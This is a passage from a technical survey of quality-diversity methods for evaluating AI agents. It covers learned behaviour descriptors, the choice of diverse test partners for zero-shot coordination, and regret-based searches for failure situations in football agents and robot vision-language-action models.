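Nearest neighbours also become distant in high dimensions. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that, for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 1.97, while the average distance between any two points was 2.87. With the same number of points in a square, the nearest neighbour would typically be only about a hundredth of the average distance away. A policy's closest neighbours in 50 dimensions are therefore not very close, so its novelty score is a poor measure of how unusual it is.

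Real behaviour is less scattered than random points. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reports that the contrast fades more slowly when dimensions depend on one another, and *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many datasets with long descriptions vary in only a few ways. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that under some conditions the nearest neighbour is still the right one even when the relative contrast approaches zero. Positions along a robot's path depend heavily on one another, which may be why using eight of them did no harm in the hard maze.

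Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) report in *BR-NS* that most descriptors in novelty search have fewer than eight dimensions. They propose a novelty score that doesn't require finding a behaviour's nearest neighbours. A fixed network with random weights converts each descriptor into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that output for behaviours already seen in the search. A large error marks a behaviour as new. They show that the method is feasible, but leave open whether it avoids the problems of measuring distance in many dimensions.

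### Learning a descriptor from observations

In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) use a neural network to learn the descriptor. Their algorithm, AURORA, records raw observations, such as a camera image of 12,288 numbers, and trains an autoencoder to compress each observation into a few numbers (ten by default) and reconstruct it from them. Those few numbers serve as the descriptor.

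AURORA alternates between searching and learning. It fills an archive using the current autoencoder, then trains the autoencoder further on the archive's observations and recalculates every descriptor. It updates the autoencoder at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, less often as the archive settles. Each update can stretch or shrink the behaviour space, so a fixed admission distance would not work. Instead, AURORA raises the distance when the archive has more members than intended and lowers it when there are fewer.

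Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a maze robot, a six-legged robot and an arm that pushes a puck, with 20 runs each. AURORA covered the space of end points almost as well as a search that used end points directly. It also found variety that end points don't capture. In some runs it found how to roll the six-legged robot onto its back, and pucks that finished in the same area had taken more varied paths.

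In the puck experiment, though, when the researchers compared the best motions in each area, AURORA's scored lower on quality than those of the end-point search. When they limited the maze descriptor to two numbers, robots that finished close together could have very different descriptors. Training a fresh autoencoder on the same archive largely fixed this, so the gradual updates probably caused the problem. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found only a very small loss of performance when AURORA replaced a predefined descriptor.

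An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the observations, whether or not that matters for the task. If clouds move behind a robot, part of the descriptor may encode the clouds. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) addresses this with a successor, RUDA, which biases the learned descriptor towards behaviours useful for a chosen task.

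### Describing a policy by what it visits

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, start from a fuller description of behaviour, the occupancy measure. It gives the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state s and action a, with early steps counting more:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all steps t. If the agent observes the full state, under standard assumptions each policy has its own occupancy measure.

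Comparing these distributions directly is impractical, so AutoQD passes every state and action through a fixed set of random cosine functions and averages the results over a policy's runs. The distance between two policies' averages approximates a standard measure of how much their distributions differ. AutoQD then finds the few directions in which the archive's policies vary most, giving more weight to better policies, and uses those directions as the descriptor. It recalculates them as the archive grows.

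AutoQD had the highest QD-score on each of six simulated control tasks, even though the score was computed on grids of hand-made descriptors. For a four-legged robot it scored 3.61 million, compared with 1.83 million for a search that used the hand-made descriptor. As in the hardest maze, a different descriptor guided the search better than the one used for scoring. Each result is an average of only three runs.

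AutoQD was weaker on two tasks under another measure, which estimates how many effectively different policies a collection contains and weights that number by their average quality. This measure uses the same type of policy description as AutoQD, so if anything it should favour AutoQD. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AutoQD found many new but slow policies that slid forward through subtle joint movements. With a two-legged walker, it emphasised the feet too much and missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

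### Learning from earlier tasks

A descriptor can also come from experience with similar problems. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016), used randomly generated mazes and a robot with ten on-off sensors and three actions. Their basic descriptor lists how often the robot takes each action for each combination of sensor readings, which could mean up to 3,072 numbers. They ran novelty search with it on training mazes and, from each successful run, saved the behaviour of the first robot and of the one that reached the goal. Each number k in the descriptor then received a weight:

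w(k) = the average of |s(k) − i(k)|^λ over all successful behaviours s

Here i(k) is the average value of that number among the first robots, and λ sets how strongly the weights favour large differences. Behaviours that distinguish successful robots from the first ones therefore count most. Many of the heaviest weights were on moves away from the goal, which a robot needs to escape a dead end.

The researchers tested the weighted descriptor on 5,000 new mazes from each of six families. In every family, searches using it solved more mazes than searches using final position, action sequence, the unweighted descriptor or selection by fitness. The gain was largest when they scattered trees around the mazes and gave the robot six extra sensors to detect them. In training mazes with closed outer walls, the robots never met a tree, so the learned descriptor ignored trees and the search spent no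 effort on them.

The method needs a family of related tasks, some of which a search using the basic descriptor can already solve. Because it learns which differences in behaviour lead to success, its weights could suppress differences between ways of failing, which may matter to an engineer testing a target system.

### Asking people which behaviours are alike

People often find it easier to say that two behaviours look alike than to name the measurement that makes them so. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show a judge a reference solution and two others, and ask which of the two is more similar to it. A model learns to place solutions in a small behaviour space by minimising

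loss = max(0, m + distance to the similar one − distance to the other)

The loss is zero when the less similar solution is farther from the reference than the more similar one by at least the margin m. Early solutions are mostly poor, and judgements about them may not apply to better ones, so the method keeps collecting judgements about new solutions during the search.

On robotics and maze benchmarks, this method matched hand-made descriptors and significantly outperformed methods that learn descriptors without guidance. It also made a text-to-image model's pictures more varied, and people in a user study preferred them. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly found that descriptors learned from people's answers matched human requirements much better than those learned from data alone. But people's answers still reflect their expectations, and people can only compare what the experimenter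 shows them. For example, people who see only a final image of each robot can't compare the routes the robots took.

### Asking a language model to write descriptors

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) uses GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to decide which differences in behaviour count. From a plain description of a task, the model chooses four moments in a run and four quantities to measure. For grasping a mug, the moments included the first contact and the first time the mug left the table, and the quantities included the positions of the gripper and the mug. Each pairing of a moment with a quantity becomes a descriptor, so MAP-Elites maintains 16 grids. The model also writes the test for success and three candidate quality scores. After a short trial, the system keeps the score that produced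 the most successes.

The researchers compared this with two other searches. One used an expert's descriptor, quality score and success test, and the other used a single version of each written by the language model. They ran each method five times per task in simulation and counted the successful motions and the cells those motions filled in the expert's behaviour space.

| Task | Expert: motions / cells | One model-written descriptor: motions / cells | Sixteen: motions / cells |
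|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 6 / 6 | 145 / 141 | 403 / 376 |
| Open a drawer | 113 / 113 | 110 / 97 | 2,720 / 334 |
| Turn on a tap | 85 / 85 | 7,932 / 85 | 13,492 / 85 |
| Push a mug | 110 / 110 | 4,028 / 138 | 85,518 / 141 |

The sixteen descriptors made a large difference on the two tasks where successes were hard to find. In the pushing task, they produced 21 times as many motions as a single model-written descriptor but filled only three more cells, with about 600 motions per cell. Those motions may differ in how the gripper approaches the mug, but the expert's descriptor records only where the mug ends up. An archive's size is therefore a poor measure of how much useful variety it contains.

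Garrabé and colleagues distinguish descriptors that drive a search from those that describe the variety someone wants. The expert's descriptors were mainly the second kind. They gave the search few early successes to build on, although the researchers expect it would cover more of the expert's space in runs longer than the 50 generations they used. The researchers did not test several expert-written descriptors together, so the advantage may come from using sixteen grids rather than from the language model.

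### Readable axes and learned ones

A hand-made axis lets an engineer state a result in words, such as "the target fails when its partner waits by the door". If the failures cluster at high values of the seventh number in an autoencoder's output, someone has to watch the runs and work out what they have in common. But a hand-made axis covers only the differences its author thought of. An experimenter who expected robots to roll over could have recorded their orientation, but the search compared only their end points.

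The experiments suggest using different descriptors for searching and for reporting. An engineer can search with one or more learned descriptors, then place the results on a readable grid. Agents that share a grid cell but lie far apart in the learned space are worth inspecting. The grid may lack a measurement that would separate them, as with the robots that reach one tile by two routes, or the agents may differ only in something like the sliding robots' subtle joint movements. Only someone who knows what the test is for can tell whether the difference matters.

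Some descriptors combine both types of axis. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes programs by two learned numbers that summarise their meaning, and by their length, complexity and general approach, such as whether they use recursion. The researchers fit the learned part once, on 1,000 samples per task, then keep it fixed. Unlike AURORA's descriptor, the learned part can't adapt to behaviours that appear later, but each position in the behaviour space means the same thing in every run.

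## How is a small panel of test partners or opponents chosen from a large pool?

A small test panel should show whether the target system responds well to each kind of partner in the pool. Partners that behave differently may still require the same response, so recent selection methods consider both how a partner behaves and what response it requires from the target.

### Why familiar partners give inflated scores

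Agents that train together develop shared habits. Two simulated cooks may learn to circle the kitchen clockwise, and then get in the way of any cook going the other way. Test partners from the same training process probably share the habit, so testing with them won't reveal the problem.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, found flaws in two common ways of choosing partners to test zero-shot coordination. Many researchers tested an agent with partners trained by the same algorithm with a different random seed. Wang and colleagues found that populations produced by one algorithm behaved alike, even with different seeds, settings and network architectures. Other researchers tested the final agents of competing methods with one another, which can pair an agent with partners from its own training set.

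*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents trained with two established methods performed worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. Language-model agents may have a similar problem. In a contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), several entrants said their agents had scored markedly higher on the development scenarios than on the held-out ones.

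An evaluator can check for overlap between training and test partners before running a test. *CooT* (2025) took agents trained to work with particular partners and swapped them between the training and test populations. Only the original pairs scored highly, so memorised responses to the training partners would not have helped in the test. The training partners' actions also differed from the test partners' actions more than a random policy's actions did.

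### How ZSC-Eval makes its candidates

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a reward for delivering soup. They built each test panel in five steps:

1. Draw a reward function at random from a family that favours or discourages particular events, such as picking up an onion.
2. Train a partner on that reward, alongside a second agent that receives only the game's ordinary reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response, meaning the policy that earns the most with that partner.
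3. Count how often each event occurs in the best response's play. These counts form its descriptor, θ.
4. Choose the set of partners whose best responses are the most diverse.
5. Add an earlier, less skilled version of the chosen partners, taken from the point in training where a pair earned about half its final score.

The partner's reward in step 1 is

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w · φ(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, φ records which events happen when the agents take actions a in state s, and w gives each event a weight. Picking up an onion, for example, can have a weight of −20, 0 or 10. At most three events have non-zero weights, which rules out very strange partners. Keeping r in the formula discourages sabotage. The researchers dropped any candidate that could not deliver a single soup even when paired with its best response. They generated up to 194 candidates per kitchen and tested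 agents with 20 or 30 partners.

### Different partners, same reply

Suppose partners P and Q both load onions into the pot, P from the left of the kitchen and Q from the right. R stands on the left, close to P, but only serves soup. The tested agent can respond by serving or loading. The table gives the number of soups each pair delivers.

| Partner | Agent serves | Agent loads |
|---|---|---|
| P: loads from the left | 5 | 1 |
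| Q: loads from the right | 4 | 1 |
| R: serves from the left | 1 | 4 |

If the descriptor is the partner's position, farthest-first selection starting from P adds Q. An agent that can only serve does as well as possible with both P and Q, so testing with them doesn't reveal that it would deliver one soup with R instead of four. Testing with P and R does reveal this, although they stand almost side by side.

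ZSC-Eval makes this choice by comparing best responses. For a panel S, it calculates

BR-Div(S) = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

The determinant of K is the squared volume of the shape that the descriptors span. For two partners, it is (θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)². Suppose θ lists the number of onions loaded and soups served by the best response to a partner, and the descriptors are (0, 5) for P, (0, 4) for Q and (12, 0) for R. P and Q have a determinant of 25 × 16 − 20² = 0, because both best responses only serve soups. P and R have 25 × 144 = 3,600, and Q and R have 16 × 144 = 2,304. The method picks P and R because they have the largest determinant.

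The program can't check every panel, so it draws subsets at random, with probability proportional to their determinants, and keeps the best one it finds.

The example also shows two weaknesses of this measure. P beats Q only because its best response serves more soup, so the measure favours pairs that do more as well as pairs that behave differently. The determinant is zero whenever the panel has more partners than the descriptor has event types, so it can't rank panels that large.

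Wang and colleagues compared this rule with one that maximises the diversity of the partners themselves, using 176 candidates from one kitchen. Their rule gave more diverse best responses, as expected, since it maximises that diversity. The partners it chose also behaved more diversely and used the counters more, which is a more informative result.

Hand-designed panels can also include different partners that call for the same response. *PopGen* (2026) tests Overcooked agents with four partners. One only loads the pot, one loads it and starts the cooking, one fetches a dish and serves, and one waits at the pot until the soup is ready, then serves it. The four are easy to tell apart, but the first two mainly need someone to serve and the other two mainly need someone to load.

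### Scoring the tested agent

Some partners make high scores easy and others make them impossible, so ZSC-Eval divides each result by what the best response achieves with the same partner:

BR-Prox(π) = the aggregate over partners i of J(π, πᵢ) / J(BR(πᵢ), πᵢ)

J is a pair's average return, and π is the tested agent. The agent that can only serve scores 5/5 = 1 with P, 4/4 = 1 with Q and 1/4 = 0.25 with R. The ratio can exceed 1 if training didn't find the true best response.

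Wang and colleagues aggregate the ratios with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half and ignores the rest. This limits the effect of outliers but can hide failures. If an agent fails completely with five of twenty partners, those five results are the lowest quarter and are excluded from the score. Someone testing for failures should therefore also report the lowest ratios.

Wang and colleagues tested seven training methods in nine kitchens. They also had 145 people play with the resulting agents in two kitchens and compared the rankings of five methods. The table shows how closely each type of test partner reproduced the ranking from human play. A value of 1 means the order was identical.

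| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval panel | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1. The advantage over imitated humans therefore comes entirely from one kitchen. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* leaves open whether rankings from simulated partners hold with people, and proposes a study to test this.

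The methods scored about the same in two widely used kitchens, where even self-play, in which an agent trains only with itself, did well. Their scores differed when the cooks had to share equipment or prepare several recipes. The methods did worse with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones, and training with a larger population helped less with the skilled partners. In a football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, self-play scored 0.20, while the other six methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81.

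HSP ranked first in 48 per cent of the Overcooked comparisons, more often than any other method. It trains its agents with partners built from event-based rewards, much like ZSC-Eval's test partners, so familiarity with such partners may explain part of its lead. In tests with human partners, HSP ranked first in one kitchen but third in the other, where ZSC-Eval had ranked it second.

Panels of this kind are still in use. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* used a panel of 12 partners. In one layout, the methods were clearly separated, with the best scoring 249.0 and the runner-up 165.5. In another, the top two scored 25.4 and 24.0, with standard errors of 8.9 and 4.3, which is too close to rank them.

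An agent can score highly without cooperating. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired four trained agents with a scripted cooperative partner in a kitchen where either cook could work alone. The agent with the highest reward failed to take up about 76 per cent of the partner's attempts to work together. Evaluators who care about cooperation therefore have to measure it separately from reward.

### How many different replies are there?

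*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2024) defines which best responses a complete set of partners should require. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some partner without one. In the kitchen example, the minimum coverage set is {serve, load}, and partners P and R are enough to require both best responses.

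Rahman and colleagues, who wanted to train robust agents, show that earlier ways of generating diverse partners can miss members of this set. In one of their games, two players each choose A, B or C and share the following reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best reply to each choice is to match it, so the minimum coverage set has three members. The earlier methods maximise the total reward of matched pairs minus a fixed positive weight α times the total reward of mismatched pairs, which favours partners that do well with their intended teammates and badly with other partners' teammates. With partners A, B and C, the matched total is 10 + 6 + 6 = 22 and the mismatched total is 16. With A, B and a second copy of B, the matched total is still 22, but the mismatched total is 12. The set with the duplicate therefore scores higher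 for any positive α, and C is left out because it works tolerably with everyone.

Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed penalty with constraints. For every two distinct pairs i and j, it requires

J(πⱼ, partner i) + τ ≤ J(πᵢ, partner i)

J(πᵢ, partner j) + τ ≤ J(πᵢ, partner i)

where πᵢ is the reply intended for partner i and τ is a small positive margin. C meets the constraints because 4 is less than 6. A second copy of B breaks them, since either reply earns 6 with either copy. The algorithm learns during training how heavily to penalise each violation.

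L-BRDiv found all three replies in this game, while the earlier methods found two. It found four or five of the six replies in a food-gathering game. Agents trained with its partners did better with unfamiliar partners than those trained with the earlier methods' partners in three of the four games. In the fourth, mismatched pairs received no reward, so the earlier methods also found every reply, and one of them did slightly better than L-BRDiv. These results come from four runs per method, with hand-written test partners.

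In most games nobody can list every possible partner, so the minimum coverage set is unknown and the experimenter has to guess its size. An engineer can still judge a panel by counting how many different best responses its partners require. If fifty partners require only six different best responses, the other forty-four add variety only in the cues the target must use to choose among those six.

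### Matching the score of the full pool

In *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023) assume that testing an agent on the whole pool would give the right score, and look for a few test cases that give nearly the same score. A test case can be an opponent, a partner or a condition such as the weather.

Their method, RPOSST, needs a set of tuning policies that have already been through every test case. It then picks m cases and gives each a weight so as to keep this error small:

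error = |weighted score on the m cases − weighted score on the full pool|

In the kitchen example, suppose the full test weights the three partners equally and scores are fractions of the best possible result. An agent that always serves scores (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75. An agent that always loads scores (0.2 + 0.25 + 1)/3, or about 0.48, and one that adapts scores 1. A panel of P with weight 2/3 and R with weight 1/3 gives these three agents scores of 0.75, 0.47 and 1. A panel of P and Q gives the serving agent a score of 1 whatever the weights, which is 0.25 too high.

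Future agents may differ from the tuning policies, and a designer may later change how much each test case matters. RPOSST therefore minimises the error in bad cases instead of the average error. It repeatedly samples N combinations of a tuning policy and a full-pool weighting, and averages the error over the k worst. With k = 1 and N = 100, it minimises something close to the worst-case error, and with k = N it minimises the average error. Morrill and colleagues prove that the result approaches the best possible test under this criterion as the optimisation runs longer. The guarantee extends to new agents only if they resemble mixtures of the tuning policies.

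The researchers tested RPOSST on a simple passing game, results from two computer poker competitions, and one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7. They held out some policies during selection, then measured the error on those. RPOSST roughly matched or beat the best simpler method, and it did clearly better in one of the poker competitions, where unequal weights mattered.

In Gran Turismo, the selection method reduced 46 opponents to two and chose the same two in 90 per cent of 100 trials. One was a strong driver that won about half its races. The other was weaker, and races against it identified the worst policies and confirmed the best, which almost always beat it. Races against these two opponents identified the same top three policies as races against all 46.

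A panel that predicts the average score well can still leave out rare partners. Suppose 998 of a thousand partners are like P and two are like R. The agent that always serves scores 0.9985 on the full pool and 1 on a test with P alone. The error is only 0.0015, so including R would barely improve the panel by RPOSST's measure. A designer can prevent this by adding a full-pool weighting in which R counts for more. Morrill and colleagues' experiments included weightings that emphasised the hardest test cases.

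The number of possible panels also limits the method. There are only 1,035 ways to choose two opponents from 46, but larger panels can have too many combinations to check. The engineer would then have to add a few opponents at a time, which can make the test less accurate.

### Diversity in competitive games

Researchers often compare agents in a competitive game by their payoffs. Each agent gets a row of results against a set of opponents. These rows and all their weighted averages form a region called the gamescape, and a population counts as more diverse if its gamescape is larger. Researchers have designed several algorithms to enlarge the gamescape, hoping to approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

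Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that enlarging a population's gamescape does not always bring the population closer to equilibrium. Their counterexample extends rock-paper-scissors. One player has the moves R, P and S, plus stronger versions R′, P′ and S′, each of which beats its ordinary counterpart. That player's population contains S, R′ and P′, and can add one of two candidates.

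| | Against R | Against P | Against S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| R′ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| P′ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate 1: S′ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate 2: R or R′, half the time each | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The current opponents play only R, P or a mixture of the two. Against them, S′ gets the same results as S and seems to add nothing. Candidate 2 enlarges the gamescape because its results are new, but they are new only because it does worse against R. It never does better than R′, which is already in the population.

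S′ is the more useful addition. Without it, the best mixture of S, R′ and P′ guarantees an average payoff of 0.2 against any opponent, and adding candidate 2 doesn't change this. Adding S′ raises the guarantee to 1/3, by playing R′, P′ and S′ equally often. The gamescape can't show this advantage because no current opponent plays scissors.

Yao and colleagues instead measure how far a new policy's behaviour lies from every mixture of the existing policies. Enlarging the set of mixtures never makes a population more exploitable, meaning more open to losses against a well-prepared opponent. It may not help either, since candidate 2 also enlarges the set. The method produced less exploitable populations than earlier algorithms in a simplified poker game, Leduc poker, and on a payoff table of 888 StarCraft agents. In the card game Goofspiel, it won 62 per cent of games on average against three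 other methods.

The proof concerns the search for equilibrium play, whereas a test panel is meant to expose weaknesses in the target. An opponent that loses in an unusual way may still do that. The counterexample still applies when an engineer compares opponents by their results against a few existing agents. Two opponents with identical results against those agents may perform differently against the next target, as S and S′ do against scissors.

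### Grouping partners by who works with whom

In cooperative games, results between partners can reveal groups that a behaviour descriptor misses. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train agents in pairs, then swap members between pairs A and B and compare the results:

similarity(A, B) = (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) / (J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂))

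If each original pair earns 100, the similarity is 0.9 when each swapped pair earns 90 and 0.1 when each earns 10. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pool into groups and determines the number of groups automatically. In one kitchen, it sorted ten pairs into three groups.

Ni and colleagues train one best response per group and use a separate model during play to infer which group a new partner belongs to. This approach matched or beat a single best response to the whole pool in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Results were similar with two to five groups. In the hardest kitchen, both approaches improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the grouped approach improved more.

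*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) also groups partners by their results with one another, and calls each group a convention. It corrects for group size by drawing a convention, each with equal probability, and then a partner from within it. Suppose a pool of a thousand partners contains five conventions, one of which has only two members. A random draw from the whole pool picks one of those two 0.2 per cent of the time, but drawing a convention first picks one of them 20 per cent of the time. The engineer could similarly give each convention ten of the panel's fifty places, although the smallest would supply only two distinct partners.

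A sorting method can group partners wrongly if its assumptions don't hold. One of the two methods in *ConventionPlay* assumes that partners who follow the same convention can work together. This fails when a task needs two different roles, because two cooks who both insist on serving are alike but deliver nothing. In the kitchen example, P and Q belong in the same group because they call for the same reply, but they would do badly as a team. An engineer who scored them only with each other would not see that they belong together. Comparing how each does with a range of other partners avoids this mistake.

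Sriraman and colleagues add that some partners can follow several conventions. Most training methods use partners with one fixed convention, which teaches an agent to follow its partner's convention even when the partner could switch to a better one. They therefore train with additional partners that can each adapt to a limited set of conventions, so the agent has to find out what its partner can do. The resulting agents did better than those from existing methods when the test partners could follow more than one convention. A panel of only fixed partners would not measure this skill, because the agent could not get any of them to switch.

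## How are diverse test situations found for game agents and robots?

Trained agents have to cope with more than partners and opponents. A football team may have to attack from an awkward position, and a robot may have to work after someone has moved the lamp or tilted the camera. Researchers search for such situations with the same MAP-Elites loop, but the archive holds situations instead of agents, each scored by how badly the tested agent does in it. A mutation might move a player or a lamp, and the descriptor summarises the situation or the agent's reaction to it.

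The simplest score is the number of failures, but it rewards situations in which any agent would fail. If the ball starts a metre from an undefended goal with an opposing striker behind the ball, every team concedes. A search that counted goals conceded would fill its archive with positions like this.

### Regret as a test score

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, avoid hopeless positions by scoring regret, the gap between the best possible result in a situation and the target's result. Their method, MADRID, defines it as

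regret(θ) = V(π*, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

Here θ is the situation, π_T is the target and π* is the best possible policy. V(a, b) is a team's average result when policy a controls it and policy b controls the other team. The opponent is the target in both terms, so regret is what one team would gain by swapping the target for the best policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* explains that this favours useful tests because regret is low both in easy situations, where the target already does well, and in hopeless ones, where the best policy fails too.

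Nobody knows the best policy for 11-a-side football, so MADRID uses a set of reference policies to compare with the target policy. No reference can do better on average than the best policy, so the gap between a reference's average result and the target's is a lower bound on the true regret. A team's result is 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither side scores.

| Reference against target | Target against itself | Estimated regret |
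|---|---|---|
| Scores (1) | No goal (0) | 1 |
| No goal (0) | Concedes (−1) | 1 |
| Scores (1) | Concedes (−1) | 2 |
| Concedes (−1) | Concedes (−1) | 0 |

The last row is the undefended goal, which now earns nothing.

The lower bound holds for true averages, but MADRID estimates each average from only four trials. Suppose the reference and the target each have an even chance of scoring from some position and never concede. The true gap is 0, yet about one in 256 such positions will show a gap of 1 because the reference scores in all four trials and the target in none. MAP-Elites keeps the highest estimated gaps, including those produced by chance, so an engineer should replay the archived positions before relying on them.

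### Weaknesses in a football agent

The target was TiZero, which had learned to play simulated football over 45 days on a large computing cluster and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin. The policies control ten players on each side, and the game's own program controls the goalkeepers. A situation is a list of 42 numbers giving the coordinates of the 20 players and the ball. Each trial ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

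MADRID's descriptor is the position of the ball, with 160 cells covering the pitch. The archive has another axis for the reference policy. The 51 reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's easy, medium and hard scripted players. Each of the resulting 8,160 cells holds the game situation in which one reference most outperforms TiZero with the ball in one part of the pitch.

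Keeping the references apart matters because averages can hide the worst combination. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* gives an example with four environments and three opponents. The environment and the opponent with the highest average regret produce a regret of only 0.4 when paired. Another pair produces a regret of 0.6, although neither its environment nor its opponent has the highest average.

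Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first drew random positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is stronger than every reference in random positions. The second kept the archive but filled it with new random positions instead of mutating stored ones. It nearly matched MADRID at first but then fell behind, which suggests that positions where TiZero has high regret tend to be near positions where its regret is even higher.

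In about 90 per cent of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero. The references scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time, and most of the other trials ended without a goal. Regret tended to be highest when the ball was near the goal the reference was attacking. A reference doesn't have to be strong to be useful, but stronger ones help more, since later versions of TiZero revealed larger gaps than early ones when used as references.

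The researchers then watched the highest-scoring positions and described eleven kinds of weakness. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, so they often missed easy shots that a reference agent slowed down to take. In one position, three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. In others, a player ran back and forth without purpose, or the whole team ran the wrong way and left one attacker alone.

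Someone had to watch the videos to sort the positions into these eleven kinds. The archive groups positions by where the ball is, which shows where on the pitch TiZero struggles but not what goes wrong, since an offside pass and a shot from a narrow angle can start from the same cell.

### Cells built from a robot model's activations

Ball position is a natural descriptor for football, but it is harder to know in advance which changes matter for a robot that works from camera images. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a paper on simulated industrial robot tasks, points out that different layouts do not always require different capabilities from a policy. A descriptor based on layout could therefore fill an archive with scenes that look different but pose the same problem.

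*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* takes its descriptor from inside the target robot model instead. The search method, Q-DEG, repeats five steps:

1. CMA-ES, the optimiser that learns which directions of change pay off, proposes eight environments. Each is a list of 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the light and some colours. The instruction stays the same.
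2. A repair program makes the smallest change that keeps the instruction true. If the robot must pick up the bowl next to the plate and the two are now far apart, the program moves them together.
3. The target attempts the task four times in each environment. Q-DEG records the failure rate and the activations in the last layer before the model's action output, taken at the start of each attempt.
4. Q-DEG averages these activations, which the researchers call policy embeddings, and compresses them to two numbers. Those numbers place the environment in one cell of a 100 × 100 grid.
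5. CMA-ES receives a score for each environment and moves its next proposals towards the highest scorers.

The researchers describe the embedding as the model's "first impression" of a scene. Two scenes that look different to a person share a cell if they produce similar activations. The embeddings contain between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Q-DEG reduces these to two, which capture about half of the variation, so it may lose some differences that matter to the task.

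Q-DEG tries to maximise the sum, over all filled cells, of the highest failure rate in each. This is the QD-score with failure as quality, so ten near-copies of one bad scene count only once. Using this sum directly to guide CMA-ES would work poorly because four attempts allow only a few different failure rates, and most proposals would tie by adding nothing to the sum, since they don't beat the highest failure rate already in their cell.

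Q-DEG therefore borrows CMA-MAE's slowly rising threshold t for each cell, and scores an environment by

score = failure rate − t − size of the repair

If three successive environments fall in the same new cell, and each has a failure rate of 0.75 and needs no repair, then with α = 0.1 their scores are 0.75, 0.675 and about 0.61, so unexplored cells become more attractive. When no proposal in a batch scores above zero, the search picks a filled cell at random and restarts from the environment in that cell with the highest failure rate.

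### What the robot search found, and what retraining changed

The three targets were π₀-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅. Each succeeded in more than 96 per cent of attempts at the ten standard pick-and-place tasks. The researchers gave every search method 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 environments, and counted the environments in which the target failed at least once but not always. They also measured variety as the average distance between image features of the opening scenes.

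One comparison method varied the standard scenes at random, but its environments stayed close to the originals and caused few failures in the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅. The other used CMA-ES to maximise failure alone. For two of the models, it found about as many difficult environments as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few configurations. For π₀.₅, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG found more difficult environments than either alternative. Q-DEG's environments were also the most varied for all three models by average distance, although this measure can overstate variety when a set consists of a few distant clusters.

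The researchers then retrained each model on its own successes in the difficult environments, using the shortest from each. They added some of the original training data to limit forgetting and held back a fifth of the environments for testing. The table shows success rates, in per cent, before and after retraining with Q-DEG's environments.

| Test environments | π₀-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
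| Standard tasks | 96.8 → 89.6 | 96.2 → 93.8 | 98.4 → 95.6 |
| Held back from random variation | 29.2 → 48.7 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 77.4 → 88.1 |
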